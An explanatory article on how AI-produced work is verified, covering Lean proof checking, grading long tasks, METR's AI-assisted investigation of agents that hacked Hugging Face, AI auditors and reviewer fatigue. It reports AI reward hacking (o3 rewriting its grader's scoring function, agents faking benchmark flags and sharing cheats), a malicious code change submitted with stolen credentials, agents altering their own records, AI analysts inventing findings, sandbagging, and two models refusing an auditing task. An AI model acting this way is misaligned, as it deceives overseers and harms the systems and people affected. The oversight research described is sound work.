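In at least one case, the AI noticed an important error that all 12 experts had missed. A biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, but they do so before meiosis begins. The experts had initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough about the subject to judge it.

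Dong and colleagues suggest using experts' disagreement with the AI as a signal for further review. How well this works depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 10 of 100 scores were wrong, and experts disputed scores at the rates in this study, they would dispute about four of the wrong scores and nine of the correct ones. A second reviewer could probably handle those 13 scores, but would not see the other six or so wrong ones.

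## Work too large to read: computer-checked proofs and agent logs

The teachers in the EduPanel experiment could watch each video in full, but by 2026 AI systems were also producing work that would take people months or years to read. Length mattered surprisingly little for mathematical proofs, because an ordinary computer program can check them. No such program exists for the logs that AI agents leave as they work, so the people who investigated one large incident had to rely on other AI agents to read them.

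### How a proof checker works

Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, shows how hard it can be to check a proof by reading it. The proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on extensive computer calculation. A panel of referees spent about four years checking it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step, which took until 2014.

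On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version rewritten in Lean was ready the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

Lean is a language for writing mathematics and also the program that checks what people or AI systems write in it. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even goes roughly like this:

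1. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. (This is the definition.)
2. Since a and b are even, a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m.
3. Therefore a + b = 2k + 2m.
4. By the distributive law, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
5. So a + b is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

Lean accepts a step only if it follows from a small set of logical rules or from a theorem that Lean has already checked. If the author had written 2(k × m) in step 4, Lean would reject that step. Harder theorems need many more steps, but Lean checks each step the same way.

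The part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof is a fairly small program. It checks only the finished proof, so an AI can guess or try a million dead ends along the way. Confident writing doesn't help a proof pass. Hiding a flaw among a hundred plausible steps can defeat a human judge in a debate, but it doesn't work on Lean, which checks every step.

A bug in Lean could still let a false proof through, so careful users also run independently written checkers. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, which shows whether the author assumed the hard part instead of proving it.

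A very hard result can therefore be easy to verify. Complexity theorists had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since 2002. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of it, with a Lean version, on October 6, 2026. Someone who knows no complexity theory can run the Lean check.

### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive" when translating the theorem into Lean, an AI could disprove the mistranslated statement in one line, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, because the mistranslated statement is false.

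The mistake can be much harder to spot in a research problem. The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which every object gets one of k colors, and each constraint links two objects so that the color of one determines the color of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that for large enough k, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish puzzles in which some coloring satisfies 99% of the constraints from puzzles in which no coloring satisfies more than 1%. It also covers percentages even closer to 100% and 0%, with k allowed to grow as needed.

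Suppose the formal version fixed k at 50. A random coloring satisfies 2% of the constraints on average, so every puzzle has a coloring that satisfies at least 2%, and the second kind of puzzle doesn't exist. The formal statement would look almost the same as the real one but describe a trivial problem.

Single words also matter in the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that gives a counterexample, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer checkers.

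The answer would be an easy yes if the word "closed" were removed. If "Hilbert" were replaced with "Banach", which allows a wider class of spaces, there would be counterexamples, known since Per Enflo's work decades ago. Lean would accept a correct proof of any of these versions, so an expert still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

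Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show how valuable the result is. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI's proof introduces a completely new construction. Someone has to understand the proof and the earlier attempts to know that.

The question of credit came up with OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), said that the earlier human work behind it hadn't been properly credited. A proof checker can't detect missing credit, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. The result is half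 of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

### Passing the test without doing the task

When Lean accepts a proof, the mathematician has the proof they wanted, whereas passing tests is only evidence that a program is good. For example, if the tests check sorting on three particular lists, a program that stores the three answers will pass even though it can't sort.

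Adding tests makes this harder, but an AI may also be able to change the test. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a case from an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system for solving programming contest problems. It found that it shared a software library with the grader and edited the scoring function to count every submission as correct, so someone who saw only the score would have thought the system was perfect.

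This is reward hacking, and impossible tasks encourage it. ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, requires AI agents to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve data called a flag as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimate about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. In July 2026, agents taking the benchmark at OpenAI worked out how to produce the flags without breaking in. They expected a second check to catch them, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented one and the flags would have passed.

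Suppose an AI honestly passes 30 of 65 solvable tasks and passes 10 of 35 impossible ones by cheating. Its score is 40%, and a quarter of its passes are cheats. If developers also used these tasks for training, every reward on an impossible task would be for cheating.

It's hard to say how often AI agents do this in ordinary use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and about 1,200 of them joined a message board where they mostly shared ways to cheat. If there were at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% joined, but others may have cheated alone, and a benchmark with so many broken tasks isn't typical. METR has also documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These are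 only the known cases, and there is no total number of runs to compare them with.

Automatic checks are still useful to developers because they are cheap and often work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

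### Grading work that takes days

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

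Even when software can grade the answers, someone has to find out how long the tasks take people. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 new tasks that each take 32 hours. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

Work without checkable answers needs human graders too. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

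AI graders would save time, but on another METR task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Suppose, for example, that experts need four hours to grade one piece of work, and a model passes on 10 of 20. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Halving that range would take about 80 pieces of work and 320 hours of grading, and a newer model might be released before the grading is finished.

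Training takes far more expert time. If a reward model needed 10,000 comparisons, each between two such pieces of work, judging them would take experts 80,000 hours, or about 40 working years. Developers could train on shorter tasks and hope that what the AI learns carries over to longer ones, as it did to some extent with book summaries. They could also give experts AI help, but they would need to know how reliable that help is on work this long.

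### Reading 1,300 transcripts with AI help

METR had to rely on such help in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym had also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

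The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words per minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript and about 65 working years to read them all.

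Instead, the investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed large teams of other agents. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens per minute, enough in principle to go through 2.6 billion tokens in under seven minutes. They used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment for the investigation.

This solved the problem of reading speed but left the investigators with a new pile to read, because the AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. Their reports were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. METR describes several mistakes:

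- One analyst missed a large amount of data when it made an early draft of a chart, and the investigators didn't realize this for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
- A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, but failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

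METR worries about the third mistake more generally, because the AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. It therefore thinks its report may be too charitable to those agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

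To check what they could, they read selected excerpts themselves and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could also compare their estimates of when actions happened with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out whether important transcripts were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

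Starting from the messages was a good idea because it could reveal something that was missing. Checking excerpts that an AI analyst chose can only reveal mistakes in what it reported. Suppose an analyst reports 1,000 findings, and a person checks 50 at random and finds them all correct. The error rate is then probably below 6%. But if the analyst overlooked 500 important events, this check won't reveal them. To estimate how much it overlooked, someone has to read randomly chosen parts of the transcripts without its help. Even this wouldn't reveal everything, because agents had altered the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious cases.

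METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time wouldn't have made most of the AI analysts' mistakes. But that would have taken 65 years, and AI help made it possible to understand the incident much faster. AI help should probably be compared with three people reading a tiny fraction of the transcripts in six days, and it seems much better than that.

### How much can AI auditors catch?

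METR couldn't measure how many important events its analysts had missed, because nobody knew the full list. Hall and Thompson could measure misses because they used agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had already labeled for misbehavior. They asked several AI models to find the bad ones. When the models were set to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without misbehavior, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task.

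These are good results, but false alarms become a problem when bad behavior is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. At these rates for sandbagging, an auditor would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 495 others. A person would then have to read 575 transcripts to find the 80, and would miss the other 20.

The same auditor can still give a useful estimate of how common the behavior is. It flagged 5.75% of the transcripts, and it would have flagged 5% if all were innocent, so the share of bad ones is about

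(5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%

Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behavior is, but not yet suitable where people need to catch nearly every case. Even the estimate requires knowing the false alarm rate precisely. If that rate were really 5.5%, the same calculation would put the rate of bad behavior at about 0.3%.

The reference labels came from people, so the test provides little evidence about misbehavior that human reviewers would miss. The sandbagging was usually artificial, because researchers had told the model to sabotage the task and then removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning.

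### A model trained to answer questions about other models

METR's analysts were general-purpose agents. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes that Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for understanding AI systems, train a model specifically for oversight. The model would first learn from the results of a huge number of experiments on the AI that people want to understand, then practice on oversight tasks with answers that can be checked, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language.

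The most interesting part is how people would check its answers. The oversight model would turn a question into a short program that anyone can run. For sandbagging, Steinhardt's example program works like this:

1. An AI model writes 20 tasks of a certain kind, such as moderately difficult programming problems.
2. The AI under study does each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without it.
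3. Another AI grades the technical skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average grade is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

The oversight model is meant to find kinds of tasks for which the answer is yes. People can run the program themselves, so they don't have to trust the model's explanation. Running programs also produces correct answers to train on, so Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be "wrong".

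This brings oversight closer to proof checking, and people again have to judge whether the formal question is the right one. An AI might write more cautiously when it sees a safety label, and the grader might mistake caution for lack of skill. An AI that recognizes the test even without the label would do equally badly both times, and the program would report no sandbagging.

Unlike a proof, an experiment can also succeed by luck. If the difference in grades typically varies by about 3 points from task to task, an AI that isn't sandbagging has about a 1.3% chance of showing an average gap above 1.5 points across 20 tasks. An oversight model that searched through 1,000 kinds of tasks would find about 13 such false results. People can run the program again on new tasks, and most of the false results will disappear.

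Steinhardt's proposal is still a plan, with no finished model to judge. It is also better suited to questions about how a model tends to behave than to questions about what happened in a particular week. An incident involving 1,200 agents is hard to repeat, though investigators could rerun one of the models from some point in a transcript to see how often it makes the same choice. METR wants outside investigators to have this kind of access, according to The Decoder.

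### What reviewing does to the reviewer

Better AI reviewers may leave people less able to check them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which pointed out that people who supervise an automatic system get little practice at the work but have to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

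AI agents often ask a person to approve their next action. Someone who has approved the last 200 requests without a problem probably won't read the next one carefully. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who leave the work to agents lose the skills they need to judge it, and newcomers may never learn them.

The most important part of their argument for human feedback is a possible loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success, a tired reviewer's approvals become training data. The AI then learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely. GPT-4o's flattery also came partly from users' approval, but here the reviewers could be getting worse while the AI learns to please them.

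Fatigue and over-reliance are well documented, but the evidence for lost skills is weaker. It comes largely from other kinds of work and from people's own reports, and includes an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The loop is a prediction that nobody seems to have measured. Experiments on fact-checking had mixed results. A month of discussing news with an AI made people worse at judging news on their own, while Google DeepMind's raters got better with practice.

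Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, they argue, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because tired people won't read them closely.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose a company plants 20 errors a month, and a reviewer catches 16 in January but only 8 in June. That is fairly clear evidence that the reviewer has become worse at catching errors, whereas shorter review times could mean that the agent's work had improved. The reviewer can then take a break or switch to other work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that companies might use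 the results to judge employees' performance.

Another recommendation is for reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. A programmer can set aside a day to write code. It's less clear how a reviewer of agent logs would do this, since reading a single transcript like METR's in full could take two and a half weeks.
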